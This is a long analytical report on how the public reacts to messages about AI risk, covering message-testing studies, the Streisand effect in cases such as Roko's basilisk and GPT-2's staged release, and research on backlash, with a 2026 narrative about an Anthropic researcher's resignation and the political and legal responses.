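In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested this approach in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show which parts of a script they like. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script for the first round, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

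In the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

The testers also recorded what they had got wrong, which is rare in this field. They had thought they would need to start with current worries, such as jobs and harm to children, to gain the credibility to introduce catastrophic risks. They had not foreseen that they would also need a real example of harm. They could have partly anticipated this from Broockman and Kalla's advice to tell people something they don't know.

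Other things changed between rounds besides the incident. The August script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it used the more popular claim that AI is dehumanizing instead of the claim that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for regulation, and it said the opposing "techno-optimistic" script it tested contained "a wide variety of weak arguments".

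If most Americans were as unaware of the attack as these participants were in August, that may explain why the July letter from AI company staff drew a weaker response than Coxon's thread did.

A small survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also casts doubt on appeals to authority. The group's report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four polls of about 570 people in total, including 500 in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

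In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which AI Impacts found interesting because people rely on it so often in public.

A commenter suggested that participants had good reason to lower their estimates if they learned that experts' estimates were lower than their own. Participants read that experts put substantial credence on human extinction, with 5 percent given as an example. Their own estimates beforehand had a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. By the same logic, Evan Hubinger's statement that the risk was above 10 percent could have reassured anyone who had assumed it was higher.

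This is only a guess, and a proper test would show different expert figures to different groups. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main poll, so an argument's rank could be due to chance. One of the eleven was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, even though it isn't an argument for danger. This suggests that many people weren't reading closely, or that "compelling" meant something different to them.

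AI Impacts predicted some of the results. The arguments its researchers considered weakest were also roughly the worst at raising estimates. But the first poll surprised them, because 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. They now think this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. A campaigner who tests a message without counterarguments will probably overestimate how well it will do once critics respond.

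The most successful arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using tools that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments that presented AI systems as a new species or as rival agents were less successful. National polls fit this pattern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own, but more worry about people using models to harm others. A Quinnipiac poll found a similar difference.

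### Does it matter if a text describes AI as a person?

Critics often object to saying that a language model "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates" because they expect such wording to exaggerate what AI can do and feed public fears. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does.

The researchers took three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, and wrote two versions of each. One version of a passage stated that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants read seven or eight pages and answered questions about AI before and after. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 in the analysis.

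The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 attitudes, including fear of losing control over AI, trust in safety testing and expectations about jobs. With the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 results favoured the conclusion that both versions affected readers in about the same way. The other result was inconclusive. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading such language.

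To check that reading could change people's views at all, the researchers had 97 of the 815 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead. These readers came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the effect on society was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, it was about 37.

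But even this packet didn't clearly change how much readers feared that humans would lose control of AI. The group was small, and the questions on that subject were different before and after reading, so the test may have missed an effect. The experiment gives forecasters no clear support for assuming that people will absorb the central claim of a text about catastrophe.

### An evening at Harvard

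The largest reported change in beliefs comes from a study with one of the weakest designs. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

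The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. The median exaggerates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent or 60 to 80 percent. If five people choose ranges with midpoints of 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70, the median is 50 and the mean is 54. If one of those who chose 50 then moves up to 70, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by only 4.

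About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the book, and 93 percent of them already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Anyone who lost patience and left early would be missing from the matched answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may also have felt they were expected to give a higher number after an hour with the author.

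The differences within the audience are more useful to a forecaster than the overall change. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups were very small, but the trend across all levels of familiarity was statistically significant. If the trend holds more widely, the same talk would have had less effect after September, when many more people had already heard the argument.

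### Which of these tests deserve the most trust?

The table compares the seven tests of messages. A test can measure a persuasive effect, as defined earlier, only if it includes a comparison with people who did not see the message.

| Test | Participants | Comparison | Possible stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 online | Random groups, including one with no headlines | None obvious |
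| Johanna | 1,200 online | Random groups, including a control group | Student project with a grant from Lightspeed Grants |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 online | Messages ranked against each other | Authors work in advocacy and campaigning |
| Engagious | Focus groups | One script in July, another in August | Testers wanted a script that would win support for regulation |
| AI Impacts | About 570 in polls | The same people before and after | The group publishes arguments about AI risk |
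| Hou and colleagues | 815 online | Random groups with different wording, but only before and after for the Doomsday packet | None obvious |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 at a public talk | The same people before and after | Soares gave the talk and wrote the book |

Only two studies, one by Hoes and Gilardi and one by Johanna, compared readers of extinction messages with a control group. In both, the messages raised readers' estimates of the danger, and Hoes and Gilardi found this in more than one sample. The safest prediction is therefore that such messages will make people think the danger is greater, at least for the first few minutes after reading.

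Researchers' stake in a result matters most when they find what they wanted to find. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause extinction, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They still reported that such warnings did worst, so their ranking is more believable than the same ranking from people who find the subject silly. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about Emma Hoes, who called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" on social media but published a result that helped the people who hold them. Soares's evidence doesn't gain credibility in this way, because his talk appeared to work, as he wanted.

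All seven tests measured opinions during or straight after exposure, so none could show whether a message's effect lasted. A message that still worked a month later would be far more valuable to a campaign than one that people forgot within days.

The claim about mobilization most needs a better test, in which people are randomly assigned to see different messages and researchers record what they do. Some of the data may already exist, because Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, although their article concentrates on other outcomes. Anyone could use their public data to check whether the extinction headlines led to more signatures than the headlines about immediate harms, or than no headlines.

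## When does trying to keep something quiet spread it?

People who work on AI risk sometimes want less attention. A researcher may leave out a dangerous detail, a moderator may delete a post, and a company may ask its staff to withdraw a paper. Each of them is forecasting how people will react, and expects fewer to learn the information than if they did nothing.

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information makes it spread more widely. Counter-productive secrecy is a related mistake, in which people draw attention to their own information by conspicuously withholding it.

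### Six downloads

In February 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million because his online photos of the California coast included one of her house. Jansen and Martin (2015) report in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* that the picture had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, it had more than 420,000. A court dismissed the case that December, and Streisand had to pay Adelman's legal fees, according to Lehmann in *The Streisand Effect Shows Why Suppressing Information Can Backfire*.

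The case is unusually clear because we have a good idea of what would have happened if she hadn't tried to suppress the photograph. It was one of more than 12,000 in the collection, and almost nobody had looked at it.

### Why suppression attracts attention

People follow quarrels even when they have no interest in the subject. A star suing a photographer over a picture of a roof is news even though the picture isn't, and a journalist can't explain the lawsuit without mentioning the picture. In 2002 Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut sued Phillip Bonaffini for speaking to a newspaper in apparent breach of a confidentiality agreement. His wife had caught an infection during heart surgery at the hospital and died. The lawsuit immediately made national news, and the hospital soon dropped it.

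Suppressing information takes money, time and goodwill, so people also infer that the information is worth hiding. In 2009 Trafigura, a commodity trading company, obtained a British court order that stopped The Guardian from reporting either a parliamentary question about toxic waste in Ivory Coast or the existence of the order itself. The Guardian published a statement that it could not report a question in Parliament. By the next morning Twitter users had identified the company, the politician and the question.

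This signal is weaker when someone routinely suppresses information. Outsiders learn very little from a company's silence about one project if it keeps all its research secret, but they learn much more from a missing paper if the company publishes nearly everything.

Finally, censorship makes people angry, because it restricts the audience as well as the speaker and because many people object to it on principle. Angry people share more, and some seek out the information to defy the censor, a response psychologists call reactance. When the US government pressed internet companies in 2010 to cut off WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, activists set up hundreds of copies of the site.

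Most famous cases involve all three mechanisms, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But the mechanisms call for different precautions. For example, a polite private request avoids a public quarrel and probably causes less anger, but the recipient still learns from it that the information matters.

### How censors limit the damage

Jansen and Martin describe five tactics that censors use to reduce outrage, each with a countermeasure. The table's last column summarizes how they apply this scheme to the Streisand case.

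| Censor's tactic | Target's countermeasure | Streisand's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the censorship | Expose it | The lawsuit became public |
| Belittle the target | Show the target's worth | She didn't try, and the photographs served to document coastal erosion |
| Reinterpret events | Describe them as unjust | She called it privacy, and her opponents called it censorship |
| Use official channels to give an appearance of justice | Avoid or discredit those channels and seek public support | She used a court to make her demand, not to calm people down |
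| Intimidate or reward people | Resist | The demand for $50 million increased the outrage |

Governments can use all five tactics, but a private person like Streisand can't use most of them effectively. Jansen and Martin think that the powerful side usually wins. Hiding the censorship is sometimes enough by itself to keep something quiet. Investigators published details of Echelon, an electronic spying network led by the United States, in the 1970s and 1980s, and a book on it followed in 1996. Specialists knew about it, but most of the public did not until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

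The outcome also depends on how the target responds. A target who quietly complies with a legal threat gives journalists nothing to write about. When McDonald's sued two British activists over a critical leaflet, the activists fought the case and refused a settlement that would have required confidentiality. The dispute became an international campaign and a public relations disaster for the company.

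A forecaster can check some of the relevant facts in advance, such as whether the target has a large following, allies in the press, a record of giving in, or anything to lose by speaking out. These are easier to determine than whether the public will find the information interesting.

### Blocked websites in Pakistan and Turkey

Most evidence for the Streisand effect is anecdotal, but a few researchers have measured it. Nabi, in *R̶e̶s̶i̶s̶t̶a̶n̶c̶e̶ censorship is futile* (2014), used public data to study website blocking in Pakistan and Turkey. Pakistan blocked YouTube in February 2008 over "Fitna", a film critical of Islam, and Google searches for the title in Pakistan then rose sharply. In January 2014 Turkey blocked the audio site SoundCloud, where the user Haramzadeler had posted recordings that implicated the government in corruption. Searches for that name also peaked.

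The timing fits a Streisand effect, but other explanations fit too. "Fitna" came out in late March 2008, about a month after the block, and its release could account for much of the interest. Nabi also found that daily YouTube views of a leaked recording of Turkey's prime minister jumped in March 2014, after Turkey blocked the site, but the local elections at the end of that month could also explain the jump. Nabi acknowledges that one video isn't enough to generalize from. In two other Pakistani cases, the upload and the block came too close together to tell whether the block caused the interest or the other way around.

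YouTube's popularity rankings, though patchy, suggest that the bans put some people off the site, even while interest in particular videos grew. This weakens Nabi's claim that the blocks failed to reduce use of YouTube. The site stayed among Pakistan's 11 most popular during the long ban that began in September 2012, but it fell from fourth in 2011 to between ninth and eleventh in 2013 and 2014. In Turkey it ranked between fifth and eighth during a ban that ended in 2010, and third the following year.

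### China blocks Instagram

China's block on Instagram reduced use of the site, so it had no Streisand effect on Instagram itself. The government suddenly cut off the site on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the average number of people using Instagram each day fell by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376.

The other 53 percent kept posting by using software that got around the block. One such app, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The same software gave them access to every other blocked site. Twitter sign-ups from the mainland rose by more than 600 percent that day, and blocked pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia drew about 160,000 extra views. Readers looked up the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square as well as the protests in Hong Kong.

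Researchers call this a gateway effect. Most of the new Twitter users followed entertainers and athletes and wanted to keep up a habit, so the effect doesn't depend on anger or curiosity about the censored material. Someone who forecast only Instagram's traffic would have called the block a success and missed a setback that the government probably cared about more.

### Banned books

The best measurement comes from *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025), which used a supplier's data on library loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. In that period, school districts and public libraries removed or restricted 468 of the titles in the data. The researchers compared loans of the banned books, before and after each book's first ban, with loans of 349 similarly popular books on other subjects.

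Loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by 12 percent relative to the comparison books over the following six months. They rose by about 11 percent even in states with no bans. The increase came from books by less established authors and books that received a lot of attention on Twitter. Loans of books by more experienced authors didn't change noticeably, presumably because readers already knew about them.

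For the other 443 titles, the estimated effect was about 1 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Axios' *Banned books often get circulation bump, new study finds* (2023) reported the 12 percent figure before a journal published the study, but the word "often" in the headline is misleading because about 5 percent of the titles had a clear increase.

One reason for the difference may be that four fifths of the 468 books were banned only in batches of eight or more. A journalist can write about one removed novel but is unlikely to discuss every title on a long list. The 25 famous titles were more likely to be banned alone, and they got more news coverage.

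The data are totals for whole states, so they can't show whether the bans worked in the schools that removed the books. A school board that wanted only to keep a novel from its own pupils might have succeeded, even as readers elsewhere borrowed it more.

### How often does it happen?

These studies show that suppression can increase attention, but they don't give a base rate for the Streisand effect. To calculate one, we would need to count all attempts at suppression, including those that worked. Successful attempts leave little evidence, and a list of famous failures has no control group, as Jansen and Martin point out.

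The little evidence that covers ordinary cases suggests large backfires are rare. Google receives very many requests to remove links, and almost none lead to a scandal. When someone republished links that Google had removed, traffic to those pages did not rise on average, although it did in some cases. The average effect for the 443 less famous books was also close to zero, but even that doesn't provide a base rate, because a few of the books could have had large increases.

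An attempt at censorship can backfire even if the censor forecast the risk correctly. Some people sue on principle or to deter others, and accept the publicity. A lawyer may recommend a lawsuit because it usually works, knowing that if it fails, the client rather than the lawyer will be ridiculed.

Counting national coverage may also miss damaging publicity within a smaller group. A scuba company sued the owners of a diving forum over users' claims that its equipment was unsafe. The case never became national news, but word of it, and of the company's recent name change, spread widely among divers, who were the company's only customers.

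AI safety organizations are in a similar position. They most need to impress a fairly small number of researchers, funders and officials, many of whom read the same forums and follow each other on X. A quarrel over a deleted post can reach most of them without appearing in any newspaper. Such local scandals are probably much more common than national ones, because they need only one determined critic and a few interested readers, but nobody seems to have counted them.

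### A small chance of a large backfire

An invented example shows why the base rate matters so much. Suppose an organization expects 1,000 people to read a critical post about it. If it tries to suppress the post, there is a 90 percent chance that only 100 people will read it. There is a small chance, q, that the attempt will backfire and 500,000 people will read it. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected number of readers after an attempt at suppression is

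0.9 × 100 + q × 500,000 + (0.1 − q) × 1,000 = 190 + 499,000q

The expected readership exceeds 1,000 when q is greater than 810 / 499,000, or about 0.16 percent. The organization would therefore increase the expected readership if more than about one attempt in 600 backfired, even though suppression works nine times out of ten. A few very large outcomes account for most of the average, as they do in the spread of posts generally.

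A lawyer can't tell from experience whether the true risk is above or below that threshold. If q were exactly 0.16 percent, a lawyer who had sent 100 such demands would have about an 85 percent chance of never having seen a backfire. The lawyer would need roughly 1,850 attempts without a backfire to be reasonably confident that the risk was lower. Few people have handled that many cases, so a lawyer's assurance that "this has always worked for me" provides little reassurance even if it is true.

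The result depends heavily on the size of the backfire. If the worst outcome were 50,000 readers, the threshold would rise to about 1.7 percent. If the worst outcome were only 5,000 readers, suppression would always reduce expected readership in this example.

The same method works for a small community. Suppose the organization cares about only 200 funders and colleagues, 20 of whom would normally read the post. Suppression has a 90 percent chance of cutting those 20 readers to two, but a local scandal would make all 200 read it. Suppression then increases expected readership within the group only if the chance of a scandal is above 9 percent. This threshold is far higher than the one for a national scandal, but a 9 percent chance is quite plausible in a close-knit field.

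Expected readership isn't always the right measure. A company about to raise money might accept a tiny risk of disaster for a good chance of a quiet month, but it should know that it is taking that risk.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known case in AI risk began in July 2010, when a user called Roko posted an argument on the forum LessWrong. He argued that a powerful and otherwise benevolent AI might one day punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, so just reading the argument could put someone at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build that kind of AI, and most of the forum's users rejected the argument.

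Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied with an angry comment, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He then deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years.

*Roko's basilisk*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, quotes Yudkowsky's later explanation of what he had expected. He wrote that he had not believed Roko's argument, but feared that some variant might be harmful and saw no benefit in exposing people to it. He had "absolutely no idea that any of this would ever blow up". Hindsight could have affected this recollection, though he was admitting a mistake rather than claiming foresight. Within months of the deletion, a member of the forum wrote that Yudkowsky had been willing to accept some bad publicity, so he may have foreseen some criticism but not its scale.

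The same member thought more people had already read and considered the idea than would have if the post had stayed up. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki, a website that criticizes pseudoscience, and concluded from Yudkowsky's comment that LessWrong's users believed the argument. The entry grew into a separate article, which remained the main source on the subject for years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

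Reddit moderators temporarily deleted Yudkowsky's response to the comic. A user promptly linked to a saved copy in *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the episode. Much later, IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* was still attracting readers by calling the idea a "banned thought experiment".

All three mechanisms applied. There was a public quarrel, a leading thinker on AI had treated an idea as possibly dangerous, and the ban offended people who valued open debate. The ban also made coverage less accurate, because LessWrong's users could not discuss the argument on their own forum, where they might have explained that few of them took it seriously. A forecaster who considered only how many people would hear of the argument would have missed this effect.

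We can't know how many people would have heard of the basilisk if Yudkowsky had done nothing. Most forum posts disappear quickly, but this one resembled a chain letter or a ghost story, so someone might have spread it anyway. We also can't easily separate the effects of the deletion, the angry comment and the long ban. A private request to Roko might have worked, since he later regretted publishing the post. *Roko's basilisk* warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

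### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the dangers of very large language models. They warned that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. In the title, they called the models "stochastic parrots".

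In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would discuss a date for leaving if Google didn't meet them. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication.

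Google never published a forecast of the reaction, but its managers presumably expected the request to stay internal, as such requests usually do. Reuters reported later that month that Google had asked other researchers to use a more positive tone in their papers. Hardly anyone outside the company had heard of those cases, and they might have stayed unknown without the dispute over Gebru.

This time the target was unusually well placed to fight back. Gebru was already famous for research on errors in facial recognition, and she had a large Twitter following and allies inside and outside Google. Thousands of people, including many Google employees, signed a letter of protest. Journalists obtained the unpublished paper and described its contents within days. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized for how the company had handled her departure. The paper appeared at a conference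 in March 2021, and the American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

Very few conference papers have that kind of influence, so the dispute almost certainly brought this one more readers in its first few months. Its later fame is harder to attribute to the dispute, because ChatGPT made large language models an everyday topic two years later, and a paper with a memorable name for them might have done well anyway. Much of the early coverage was about how Google had treated a prominent Black researcher, not whether it had suppressed her findings. If Google had blocked the paper but kept Gebru, far fewer people might have heard of it.

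Google's managers may not have been trying to limit the paper's readership. If they only wanted to keep the company's name off work they considered poor, the paper's popularity would not by itself mean they had failed. But they can hardly have wanted the damage to Google's reputation among AI researchers.

### GPT-2 and conspicuous secrecy

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is different because the company withheld its own work rather than silencing someone else. In February 2019 it announced a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. At first it released only a much smaller version, citing concerns that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

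In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers were technically able to reproduce the results, and said that holding the model back would give people more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The announcement contained no forecast of how the press would react.

Headlines around the world described the model as too dangerous to release, which was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. Some AI researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and others complained that they couldn't check its results. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full-sized model. When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

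The secrecy probably attracted attention, since "too dangerous to release" makes a better headline than a modest improvement in writing ability. But GPT-2 was also a real advance, and OpenAI had published striking samples, including a fake news report about English-speaking unicorns, so we can't tell how much coverage an ordinary release would have received. Google's BERT, a language model that became very influential among researchers, isn't a fair comparison. Google had released it openly a few months earlier to much less public excitement, but BERT didn't write stories that a journalist could print.

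Whether the secrecy was counter-productive depends on what OpenAI wanted. The attention helped if OpenAI hoped to start a debate about publishing risky research. But it may also have encouraged others to build similar models, which OpenAI may have hoped to prevent, though the graduates' version still took six months. The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the secrecy worked, because the delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

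OpenAI could have drawn less attention by publishing the smaller model without mentioning that a larger one existed. Outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. But that would have prevented the debate OpenAI said it wanted, and if people had later discovered that it had hidden the model, the scandal might have been worse.

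## When does publicity turn people against the message or the messenger?

Publishing openly avoids the trouble that secrecy can cause, but it can still provoke a backlash. "Backlash" can mean at least four things. People may believe a claim less after hearing it, or critics may attack the motives of the person who made it. Political opponents may organize against the policies the claim seems to support. And if a predicted danger doesn't arrive, the public may ignore the next warning.

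A forecaster who expects "a backlash" should say which kind, partly because some kinds take much longer to appear than others. Readers react within minutes and critics within hours, but a failed prediction may not hurt anyone's credibility for ten years. Researchers have run many experiments on readers' reactions and very few on the other kinds of backlash.

### Do facts make people dig in?

Most of these experiments concern American politics, not AI risk, and many of them respond to a result from 2005. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students a mock news article about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some copies also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who read about the report agreed that Iraq had such weapons, compared with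 32 percent of those who did not. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

Only about a quarter of the 130 students were right of centre, so the percentages are based on roughly 30 people, split between those who read the correction and those who didn't.

The backfire effect was also inconsistent. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, writes that he and Reifler saw a backfire in only two of their five experiments. *Processing political misinformation* reports that when they tested the Iraq correction again in 2006, it made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. Many people nevertheless took the work to mean that corrections are generally useless or harmful. Nyhan now considers backfires extremely rare.

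Larger studies support him. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. No correction backfired, even on the kind of polarized issues where a backfire seemed most likely.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, measured opinions as well as factual beliefs, which makes their work more relevant to AI risk. They began with a definition:

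effect on a person = her attitude after the message − her attitude without it

A message in favour of gun control has moved a person away from its position if they support gun control less than they would have without seeing it. Nobody can observe the same person's attitude both with and without the message, so Guess and Coppock compared the averages of randomly assigned groups. They did this separately for people who had agreed with the message beforehand and people who had not.

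About ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, they showed Americans invented research for or against gun control. Two other experiments used videos about the minimum wage and studies of the death penalty. Almost 4,000 people took part in total. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. (Eight later corrections, listed in *Errata*, change none of the conclusions.)

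Average opinion can move towards a message even when a minority turns against it. If 70 of 100 readers move one point towards the message and 30 move one point away, the average still rises by 0.4 points. Opinions would then usually become more spread out, so Guess and Coppock checked for that too. In the gun control experiment, opinions were about equally spread out in every group. In one comparison about the minimum wage, opinions did become more spread out, but this could also happen if some people moved further than others in the same direction.

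### Why the early result mostly failed to replicate

One likely reason is that people don't answer survey questions consistently. Someone who doesn't know whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, contains meat may rate the claim that it does 4 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks. If she read a correction in between, a researcher could mistake her random change for a backfire.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether correcting 21 false claims would backfire by making people believe them more. In two experiments, 920 people rated the claims twice, three weeks apart, and about half read corrections after the first rating. No claim backfired more among people who read the correction than among people who didn't. Apparent backfires were most common for the claims that people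 rated least consistently, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between consistency and backfire. The importance people placed on a claim made no clear difference, although the theory that people defend their worldview predicts that it should.

An earlier review of 31 studies by some of the same researchers found that about half of the measures relied on a single question, but those measures produced 81 percent of the reported backfires. Backfires linked to people's worldviews had appeared only in subgroups, and not always the same ones. A researcher who checks enough small groups will find one that moved the wrong way by chance.

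Guess and Coppock mention a few exceptions. In some studies, correcting myths about vaccines made wary people less willing to get vaccinated, and in another, messages about climate change shifted Republicans' views in the opposite direction. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a failed attempt to reproduce another vaccine backfire, using more reliable measures than the original study. The climate result may be the most relevant to AI risk because it also concerns warnings about a future danger.

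In the two controlled experiments on AI described earlier, messages about extinction raised people's estimates of the danger. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect an alarming paper to make its average reader less worried about AI.

But these participants read quietly and answered questions about the subject. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence could push people's views further apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other, but they leave that for others to test. The experiments also provide little evidence of how readers feel about an author, and a person can accept a claim while distrusting whoever made it. Nor can we use the experiments to predict whether a politician will campaign against the claim or how people will remember it in ten years.

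### Attacks on Coxon's motives

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 quickly drew attacks on his motives. Two days later, the conservative website Townhall collected many of them in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). The article reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic. One critic used a conference photograph from July to argue that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic. Another called his resignation thread the start of a public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI.

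In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a milder version of the charge. He thought that Coxon's fears were sincere but that an organized movement had planned the publicity. Nathan Lambert, who also disagrees with Coxon about extinction, defended him in Interconnects as genuine and well-intentioned.

Other people were suspicious of the companies. In *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*, Kokal raised a common objection with Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, by asking why a company would develop something that it thinks could kill everyone. Laestadius replied that outsiders would find it very hard to judge how much of the warning was hype. She also wanted more attention for immediate problems such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

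These theories are hard to reconcile. If the warnings were marketing, they should have helped the companies, but President Trump complained that the regulation company leaders wanted would bankrupt their businesses. In a column, Amuse on X tried to connect the theories through funding. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is associated with a fund that supports several of the groups whose staff shared the thread. Amuse conceded that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

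Coxon wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", so he had expected at least that accusation. He seems to have been less ready to be accused of coordinating with others. When Fox News asked, he denied working with third parties, but a communications firm was reportedly helping to arrange his interviews. According to Asianet Newsable, neither he nor the firm immediately responded to questions about it.

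Coxon may have thought the question was about his decision to resign, which he says he made alone. But using a publicist is ordinary, so his denial gave critics a better story than the publicist's involvement did. If he had said "Yes, a firm is helping me with interviews", they would have had much less to reveal.

Some critics also attacked Coxon for being vague. Forlini quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and warned that general fear would lead to terrible policy. Coxon had told WIRED that Anthropic was not yet cutting corners, so he was making a forecast rather than exposing wrongdoing. Forlini agreed that Coxon should have been more specific, but thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other insiders to speak without having to prove everything.

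### Opposition from politicians

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The next day, Trump called demands for AI regulation "treasonous", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. On 14 September he began calling the danger from AI a hoax, and RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that he had rejected calls for guardrails.

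The Chinese press objected for different reasons. Amodei had written that he wanted to widen America's lead over China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a reply in China Daily, a state newspaper, that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". That reply was foreseeable, because Amodei had asked for international cooperation while describing one of the necessary partners as a rival.

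Leaders' statements may influence beliefs more than anything readers do on their own. Nyhan thinks false beliefs last mainly because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims. After Barack Obama published his birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to where it started. A warning about AI could likewise persuade people at first, then stop convincing them if their party's leader keeps calling it a hoax.

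The polls don't show whether this has happened. In the YouGov surveys described earlier, concern rose among liberals and not among conservatives, but that gap may have opened before Trump's posts. His influence has limits. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* points out that most Americans, including Republicans, oppose data centres near their homes, though he has promoted them enthusiastically.

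### Customers sue

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They say the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter from AI company staff as an early sign of coordination. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

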